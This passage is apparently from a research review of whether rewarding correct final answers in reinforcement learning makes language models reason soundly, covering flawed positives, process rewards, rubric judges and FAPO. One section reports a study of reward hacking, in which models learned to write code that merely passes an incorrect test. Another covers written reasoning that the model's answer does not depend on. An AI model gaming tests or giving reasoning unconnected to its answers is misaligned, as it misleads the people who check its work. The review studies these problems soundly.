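CoT-Pass@K uses the same formula, but c counts only responses in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

Checking thousands of long solutions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each one three times for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps. Each check ended with a verdict of yes or no. The researchers reviewed many of the difficult cases themselves and later repeated the checks with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

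Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with outcome reward on about 17,000 maths problems. Each model generated 1,024 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and the 30 from 2025. The table uses the majority verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, and its last two rows total the counts that Wen and colleagues list for each problem.

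| | 2024, base | 2024, trained | 2025, base | 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer at least once | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| Problems with a correct answer and sound reasoning at least once | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Responses with a correct answer | 2,687 | 15,644 | 1,098 | 11,051 |
| Share of these with sound reasoning | 64% | 58% | 49% | 83% |

The two models can solve almost the same number of problems when only the answers are checked. When the reasoning must also be sound, the trained model can solve far more, especially among the 2025 problems, which are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On one of these, the base model gave the correct answer 160 times but never with sound reasoning, while the trained model gave it 154 times, 136 of them with sound reasoning.

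The 2024 results are more mixed. The number of sound solutions rose from 1,717 to 9,149, but flawed positives rose from 970 to 6,495, so a smaller share of correct answers had sound reasoning. This could be because the trained model also solves harder problems, where errors are more likely, but the share also fell on some individual problems. On one, the base model gave 150 correct answers, 53 of them with sound reasoning, while the trained model gave 1,023, only 127 of them with sound reasoning. On another, correct answers barely changed, from 266 to 263, while sound solutions fell from 175 to 84.

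These outcomes would be compatible with the theorem even if it covered more than training questions. Sound reasoning can become more common overall while a particular flaw also becomes more common and wrong answers become rarer.

The figures also depend on the judge. It counts a missing justification as an error, so some "flawed" solutions may only be incomplete. But subtle errors are easy to miss, and Wen and colleagues think a larger share of the trained model's errors are subtle. On correct answers to the 2025 problems, the majority verdicts of the original judge and gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.76 for the base model and 0.66 for the trained one. The trained model's reasoning may therefore look somewhat better than it is, although all three judges' verdicts showed the same overall pattern.

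The advantage in sound reasoning did not appear everywhere. On two easier sets of maths problems, the base model could already produce sound solutions given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics questions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained from a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. Given many attempts per problem, it had no clear advantage over that starting model, even when only sound solutions counted.

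### What happened during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and judged the rollouts as it ran. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from early in training and kept rising. On new AIME problems, the model produced sound solutions more often within the first 20 steps.

Correct answers increased faster than sound reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share of sound reasoning among those answers was only about 0.7. By then, nearly every group of answers was fully correct, so correct answers with flawed reasoning got an advantage of zero. Wen and colleagues concede that a reward based only on answers may be unable to remove the remaining flaws.

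They argue that even the flawed rollouts improved. On the 2025 problems, the trained model's correct answers contained fewer errors of all four types than the base model's. When the researchers trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate rollouts from different stages of training, later rollouts produced better models, and this was generally true even of rollouts the judge had marked as flawed. A single mistake in a long solution evidently doesn't make the rest useless, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture differences in quality among flawed rollouts. But the researchers measured the copies' success by the accuracy of their final answers, which cannot show whether the copies also learned the flaws.

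It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from rewarding *correct* answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that certain language models become much better at maths even when the reward has little, no or negative correlation with the correct answer. Training with random rewards would be a useful control for the improvement in reasoning, but Wen and colleagues' experiments don't include this control.

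### Tasks designed to reveal the method

Artificial tasks make it easier to see which method a model has learned. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a very simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its task is to follow links through a graph, which it cannot do without writing intermediate steps. They prove that rewarding correct final answers leads it to learn a step-by-step method that also works on longer chains, if enough of the training questions need only a few steps. Without such questions, learning becomes infeasible. This supports the view that rewarding correct answers can produce sound reasoning, but the task leaves little room for a shortcut to succeed.

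Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, give a more detailed account of how outcome reward assigns credit. They show that with large groups, GRPO on average credits each token by

Δp = probability of success after the token − probability of success before it

A step that rules out many wrong answers at once raises this probability more than a step that rules out one, so training favours it without anyone grading the steps. But the formula measures whether a step helps to reach the right answer, not whether it is valid, so a false assumption that reliably leads to the right answer also has a positive Δp.

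To test what models learn, Pang and Wang gave a language model a function's code and one of its outputs, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or try whole inputs one after another. Both methods are valid, but derivation is much more efficient. After training with outcome reward, the model used derivation in 85% of its responses to problems like those in training and reached about 90% accuracy.

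On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time and mostly went back to trying inputs. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length, which had never happened in training. Pang and Wang then added problems with only one possible solution to the training set, because derivation has a clearer advantage on these. Accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same, but on the harder ones the model used derivation almost twice as often and was much more accurate. The two models had learned different habits from rewards for correct answers, and their accuracy on familiar problems did not reveal the difference.

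## The view that rewarding correct answers reinforces unsound reasoning

Outcome reward scores a flawed positive the same as a sound solution to the same question, so some researchers expect it to strengthen whatever reasoning a model already tends to use, sound or not. A simple model of training shows how this could happen.

### Why the commoner response gains

Suppose a model answers one question by choosing among complete responses. It gives each response i a score z_i and chooses it with probability

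p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

This is a *softmax* policy. A correct response earns a reward r_i of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward equals the success rate, J. If training raises J by gradient ascent, each score changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − J)

The bracketed factor is the response's advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. The factor p_i appears because every sample contributes to the update, and the model samples common responses more often.

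A sound response s and a flawed positive f both earn a reward of 1. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

d/dt log(p_s / p_f) = (p_s − p_f)(1 − J)

The more common of the two grows relative to the other, whether or not it is sound, and the change stops as J nears 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces 1 − J with √((1 − J)/J), and this also falls to zero. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a more general version, for outcomes with any rewards, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

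For example, suppose the model has only three possible responses to a question. It gives the sound one 10% of the time, the flawed positive 30% and a wrong answer 60%. By the time its success rate reaches 90%, it gives the flawed positive 80% of the time and the sound response still 10%. At a success rate of 99%, those shares are 95% and 4%. If the starting shares of the two correct responses had been swapped, the sound one would have become dominant in the same way.

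The model is highly idealised. In it, every response has its own score, and training follows the exact gradient with no other limits. A real language model almost never samples the same long response twice, and all its responses depend on the same parameters.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) models real training more closely by grouping rollouts into *strategies*, whose members tend to gain or lose probability together. Among correct solutions to maths problems, an update that favoured one solution helped others that used the same method much more than those that used a different one. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. But its strategies are different ways to solve a problem, so the result does not show that training favours flawed reasoning over sound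 reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. The trained model put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for exploring.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the *KL divergence* between the two models' probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the policy that is best under such a penalty:

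p_i ∝ (starting probability of i) × e^(r_i/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Two responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so the flawed positive in the example would stay three times as common as the sound response. The penalty can stop the flawed one from pulling ahead, but it doesn't help the sound one catch up.

Even this protection is weak in practice. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual form of the penalty penalizes a model for producing responses that the starting model rarely gave, but hardly penalizes it for dropping some that were common. In the example, dropping the sound response entirely would add only 0.29 to the divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the added penalty would be no larger than the reward lost if the success rate fell by 0.03 percentage points.

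### How often correct answers have unsound reasoning

The argument matters only if flawed positives are common. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counts and classifies them. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with outcome reward and collected four responses to each of 170 maths problems. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, drafted the categories. Four annotators with advanced training in maths then judged the responses to all but five problems and revised the categories. They found 131 flawed positives.

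| Kind of flaw | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
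| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The most common of these flaws, failing to check for zero, is more worrying than an irrelevant error, which may be just a slip. It is a habit that will give the right answer on most questions and fail on the few where zero matters.

The researchers suspected that miracle steps occur when a model has memorised the answer but can't derive it. To test this, they made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other flawed positives. This fits their suspicion, but they stress that it is only a correlation. An answer that is easy to guess would also tend to appear among 64 candidates.

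In a comparison with an automatic judge, the annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 correct solutions from this model, or 38%. The researchers also gave several leading models of 2025 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose these questions because they tend to produce flawed solutions, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

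*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied harder problems. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, contains solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome reward. Graduate students with maths competition experience checked every step against an official solution, and each verdict went through three rounds of review. The table covers the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

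| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answer | Sound reasoning | Share of correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

One unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, but it is still striking that none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems came with a sound solution. The answer to such a problem can be much easier to guess from small cases than to prove. If a model trained on problems like these and none of its rollouts were sound, outcome reward could only reinforce flawed ones.

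Both studies show that flawed positives are common after training with outcome reward. Neither reports how often the same models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning before that training, so the studies don't show that the reward made flawed positives more common.

### Flawed positives over the course of training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured flawed positives before and during training, using another language model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. Before this training, 20–40% of correct rollouts from three models were flawed. The share was highest on problems that a model rarely solved and much lower on those it usually solved.

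They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. On this evidence, outcome reward neither removed unsound reasoning nor made it more common among correct answers, though the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning must have grown as accuracy rose.

Wen and colleagues saw the share of sound reasoning rise during training, though only to about 70% on the typical fully learned question. They used a different starting model and judge from the other study, which may explain why the share rose only in theirs.

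A steady average could also hide opposite changes on different questions. According to the softmax model, whichever kind of reasoning, sound or flawed, starts out more common on a question should become more common with training. Wen and colleagues' counts for individual AIME problems fit this only partly. On one problem, most correct answers already rested on flawed reasoning before training, and that share grew afterwards, as predicted. On another, none of the base model's correct answers rested on sound reasoning, but most of the trained model's did. The models had not been trained on these problems, so what they learned from other questions evidently mattered more in the second case.

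Ding and colleagues tested how flawed positives affect learning by repeating the training and treating every rollout that the judge called flawed as a wrong answer. The model improved more slowly at first but eventually reached clearly higher accuracy on AIME problems. They conclude that flawed positives help a model progress early on, when it can't yet produce many sound solutions, but hold it back later by reinforcing unreliable habits.

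The early benefit fits Wen and colleagues' evidence that flawed rollouts can be useful for training. The later harm is harder to establish from this comparison because the second run received extra information from a judge larger than the model. Some of the gain may come from that information rather than from removing a harmful reward.

How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning also depends on the type of question. Ding and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind 20 correct answers per test from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with outcome reward. They found flawed reasoning in four answers on the 2024 AIME, one on the 2025 AIME, and ten on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Bad reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer when there are only a few options.

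### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A written solution can also be unrelated to how the model got its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed two measures to examine this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is a measure of how much the answer depends on the text before it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after the full reasoning. The score is

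CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing, so a low average score is strong evidence that the reasoning is vague.

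Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out line equations and calculated where the lines crossed. On a task that required several changes to a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

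If the reasoning on such tasks doesn't contribute to the answer, the model should learn them equally well without it. Yu and colleagues tested this by training copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies were on average about 5 points more accurate than the models trained to reason. On tasks with a high score on either measure, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

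Tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Outcome reward seems to have been better at preserving useful reasoning than at creating it.

Yu and colleagues found two fixes. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model briefly to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, without training it on the answers. They then applied the same outcome reward. The table shows approximate final scores.

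| Examples of reasoning | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | Higher than with none |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50–63% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 50–63% |

Even two examples made a difference, and with more examples, both measures rose during later reinforcement learning. This suggests that outcome reward can strengthen good reasoning once the model produces it often enough.

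The other repair, which needs no examples, adds a rollout's CIR or SR score to its outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tried a version that removes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained. The added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model almost never succeeded, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

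Neither measure tests whether reasoning is sound. An argument with a false step can score high on both if the answer follows from it, and a valid argument can have a CIR of zero if the model could already produce the answer without it. The results do show that a model can earn its reward without relying on its written reasoning, in which case the reward does little to make that reasoning sound.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

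Training can strengthen a model's existing tendencies even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. The model already often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, which tended to give right answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, uninformative rewards increased the share of responses with such code from about 65% to over 90%.

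The softmax model doesn't predict this. With random rewards, every response has an average advantage of zero, so neither of two responses should systematically gain probability. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so a likely token's probability can rise more in one update than an unlikely token's.

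Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and notes that random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse. One rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

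A third account is that clipping is too weak to teach anything, and that the effect depends on how strong the model already is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares training on random rewards to methods that just make a model more confident, which can bring out abilities it already has. The prompt also seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens, where the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

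The debate is unresolved, but on each of these accounts, much of what training brings out depends on the starting model. In the best-known case, the amplified habit was helpful. Nobody in this debate has shown that random rewards amplify a specific unsound habit in the same way, though none of the proposed mechanisms requires the habit to be sound.

### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

A model can also learn a bad tendency from reasoning that led to good results, as Ariana Azarbal and two colleagues showed in 2025 in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Their coding problems came with an incorrect test, so a model could either solve the problem honestly or write code just to pass the test.

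In one experiment, researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The model then hacked more than it had before training, even on the kinds of problems it was trained on.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. The model mentioned a test case in about half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In some of these cases, it considered hacking but decided against it. Training made that line of thought more common, and on other problems it could lead to a hack.

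This is direct evidence that a model can learn the wrong things from correct solutions, but the set-up was artificial. The researchers deliberately induced the suspicious reasoning, and only 146 solutions remained for training. When one of the researchers read ten of the texts at random, seven seemed harmless, so less visible features of the text may have contributed. In ordinary training with outcome reward, the effect would depend on how often a model considers cheating and then solves the problem honestly.

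### The information-theoretic argument

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a more general claim, that outcome reward biases models towards shortcuts whenever the training data allow it. Their argument rests on two assumptions. One is that, on the training data, the core feature C gives no further information about the reward R once the shortcut S is known:

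R ⊥ C | S

The other is that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. They conclude that a model can earn the full reward with an internal representation Z that depends only on the shortcut, so that

I(Z; C | S) = 0

This means that Z carries no information about the core feature beyond what the shortcut already provides.

The conclusion is correct but follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the shortcut is enough to earn the reward, a model can earn it using only the shortcut, and such a model will carry no extra information about the core feature. The proof shows that this solution exists, but the claim that training will find it depends on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn.

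The first assumption holds for the version of Waterbirds where every background matches the bird, but a few examples with mismatched backgrounds would make it false. The argument therefore applies best to flaws that never lead to a wrong answer in training, and Wen and colleagues' theorem also allows for such flaws.

Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error rate outside the training data. The bound depends on the share of problem types where the shortcut works, not on the number of examples. This supports their point that more data of the same kind won't help, but again only for a model that already relies on the shortcut.

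Their experiment used 472 maths problems in a normal version and one with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with rewards for outcomes or for reasoning steps.

| Model | Reward | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steps | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
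| Qwen2.5-7B | Steps | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Steps | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule and then calculated in the usual order of operations. But that order is sound on ordinary problems, and the models had learned it long before this training. Without results from before the training, the experiment can't show whether outcome reward strengthened the habit or left it unchanged.

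Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be more prone to shortcuts, because changing the rules lowered accuracy by 30 points for the smaller Qwen model and 36 for the larger one. But the two models kept about the same share of their normal accuracy, 56% and 55%.

### What the dispute turns on

The two views are closer than they look, and the softmax model can express both. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyses a version in which each pattern of reasoning has its own success rate. If sound reasoning succeeds with probability a_s and a particular flaw with probability a_f, then without a KL penalty

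d/dt log(p_s / p_f) = p_s(a_s − J) − p_f(a_f − J)

When every rollout uses either sound or flawed reasoning, the right-hand side equals 2 p_s p_f (a_s − a_f). Sound reasoning then gains whenever it is more reliable, however rare it is at the start, as in Wen and colleagues' theorem. This can change if there is also a third kind of rollout that mostly fails. In the earlier example, suppose the flaw gives the right answer only 90% of the time. The flaw still gains on sound reasoning at first, because it is three times as common and both do much better than average.

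As with the reliable flaw under GRPO, this reverses once most of the failures are gone. But the rarer sound reasoning has become by then, the more slowly it recovers. With only the two kinds left, sound reasoning gains about 25 times more slowly when it makes up 1% of rollouts than when it makes up half.

How often a flaw leads to a correct answer therefore matters a lot, and nobody has measured this for the kinds in the table of 131 flawed positives. The rate is also hard to define because it depends on the question. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 always gives the right answer for that fraction, but the same trick fails on most others. Training on 16/64 alone would reinforce the trick, while training on many fractions would discourage it if the model treats cancelling digits as the same method in each. Wen and colleagues' argument relies on this transfer between questions, which the softmax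 model leaves out because it describes competition on a single question.

Researchers also disagree about the facts partly because they rely on imperfect judges. In the study of miracle steps, Gemini-2.5-Pro missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, but it rejected 93 of the 555 they considered sound. Such a judge would report flaws in about 17% of the correct answers from a model whose reasoning was always sound. Ding and colleagues found that smaller judges often objected to trivial things like unsimplified fractions. If a judge's bias stayed constant, researchers could still compare results over time, but its errors may change as training makes solutions longer and their mistakes subtler.

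A decisive experiment would use a task with one sound method and one flawed method, and would not need judges because a program could tell the methods apart from the written steps. Researchers would briefly train copies of one model to use the flawed method in 10%, 50% or 90% of their attempts, and to make enough random mistakes that many attempts fail. They would also prepare sets of questions on which the flawed method gives the right answer 50%, 90%, 99% or 100% of the time. Each copy would then train on one set with rewards based only on the final answer, while a control group would receive random rewards.

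If reliability matters most, the sound method should become more common in every condition where the flawed one sometimes fails, whatever the starting mix. If frequency matters most, the method that starts out more common should usually win, and a flawed method that is right 99% of the time should still dominate when accuracy levels off. The researchers would also need to cut the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, to check that each model used the method it wrote down.

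## Can checking the reasoning supply what outcome reward leaves out?

If a judge can tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, training can use a *process reward*, which depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. Two solutions with the same correct answer can then earn different rewards. This means a process reward can still produce updates when every answer in a group is correct, which an outcome reward cannot do. However, it is hard to find a judge that a model can't learn to fool.

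### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some of the models learned only from final answers. They wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those with the right answer. Other models imitated solutions written by people.

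They also trained two kinds of reward model to pick the best of 96 solutions. An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a *process reward model* learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are right. Annotators then checked the steps in 200 correct solutions from each of ten systems.

| Training | How the system picks a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
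|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The systems in the first two rows get almost the same number of answers wrong, but flawed reasoning is much more common in the one that learned from final answers. The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a flaw counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if either annotator seeing it was enough.

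The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions even agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In short word problems, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers also learns much of what it needs to recognise wrong steps.

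Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting process reward model, built on GPT-4, scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and maths exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

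The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step, with one verdict on the whole solution, and by the final answer alone. The large process reward model supplied the step labels and the verdicts. Step labels worked best and final-answer labels worst. The verdicts probably worked better than the final-answer labels because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer for the wrong reasons.

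However, Lightman and colleagues measured only how often the solution chosen by their reward models had the right answer, and they did not use those models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that checking the steps helps pick right answers, but not that it teaches a model to reason soundly.

### Cheaper labels for steps

Human labels are expensive and contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the methods that came next. Math-Shepherd judges a step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the correct answer. OmegaPRM reduces the computation this takes by using tree search, and RL Tango trains a judge of steps directly from outcome rewards.

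These methods don't need human labels, but they bring back much of the original problem. If a solution assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and that happens to be the relevant case, continuations from that step will reach the correct answer, so the assumption will get a good label. Like the credit GRPO gives each token, the label measures whether a step helps reach the correct answer, not whether it is valid.

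*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out when labels derived from outcomes are good enough. It proves that if a judge predicts outcomes accurately, its written reasoning must reveal at least a certain amount about the individual steps. This lower bound is strong when step-level correctness largely determines the outcome and weak when the connection is loose. That fits Uesato and colleagues' result, but the connection fails in flawed positives.

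### Rubrics for each problem

A judge can also read a whole solution with instructions about what to look for. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses a separate rubric for each problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes the rubrics, with criteria such as whether a solution checks the conditions for dividing by an expression, or whether a few cases justify a general claim. The rubrics must allow for any valid method.

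Gemini then scores sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce the scores. This smaller model's scores replace the outcome reward during reinforcement learning. The researchers compared two copies of Qwen3-4B, one trained with each reward, on the 2024 AIME. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the copy trained with outcome reward solved 26.7% of the problems with sound reasoning at least once, and the copy trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. They reached a correct answer by any reasoning on about 58% and 84% of the problems, so rubrics narrowed the gap between right answers and sound solutions but did not close it.

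Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Failures to check a precondition fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

Gemini both supplied the training scores and graded the results, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators and found no sign of bias. But the same comparison suggests a smaller improvement. The annotators found flaws in 33% of the rubric-trained model's correct solutions (153 of 457), compared with 38% for the outcome-trained model. The researchers chose these solutions to test the judge, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

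The small judge also makes errors. Of the solutions it gave the top score, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those it scored zero.

### A penalty that grows with ability

Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives speed up learning at first and hold it back later, so their method, FAPO, changes how it treats them during training. A sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive earns 1 − λ, which is 0 at the default λ = 1.

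Under GRPO, the effect of that 0 depends on the other rollouts. If a share α of the group is sound and a share β is wrong, the average is α − β. A flawed positive has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one after that. These are the advantages in three possible groups of 8:

| Group | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
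| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

In the last group, where outcome reward would produce no update, the penalty restores a strong correction.

The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 85,000 solutions with correct answers, which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled. A judge can get a yes-or-no answer right by guessing, so Ding and colleagues also made it name the first faulty step and lowered its reward according to how far off it was. On a test of detecting flawed positives, its F1 score (which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms) was 89.4, slightly above the larger model's 87.8.

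They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty.

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Flawed share without penalty | Flawed share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The shares of flawed answers are based on verdicts by Qwen3-32B, which was also used to train the judge. A small human check of 20 correct answers per test also found fewer flaws with the penalty, with the count falling from 4 to 2 on one test, from 1 to 0 on another and from 10 to 7 on the third. The penalty helped least on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test.

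The timing of the switch also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 without a penalty for flawed positives. It scored 34.6 when the penalty began once sound solutions were twice as common as wrong answers, 36.8 when it began once the two were equally common, and 39.6 when it began once sound solutions were half as common. An earlier and harsher penalty worked better, which weakens the case for rewarding flawed positives at the start.

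### Claims that a program can check

Rubrics and FAPO both rely on a language model as the judge. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid this by making the model write its reasoning in a form that a program can check. Their main test is chess. The model first imitates 10,000 artificial analyses. For each of three candidate moves, an analysis states what the move captures, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules and Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The model earns a reward for accurate claims as well as for a good move.

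The table compares this method, *verifiable process supervision*, with imitation alone and with imitation followed by training that rewards only the move. The last column shows how often the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Move fits own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
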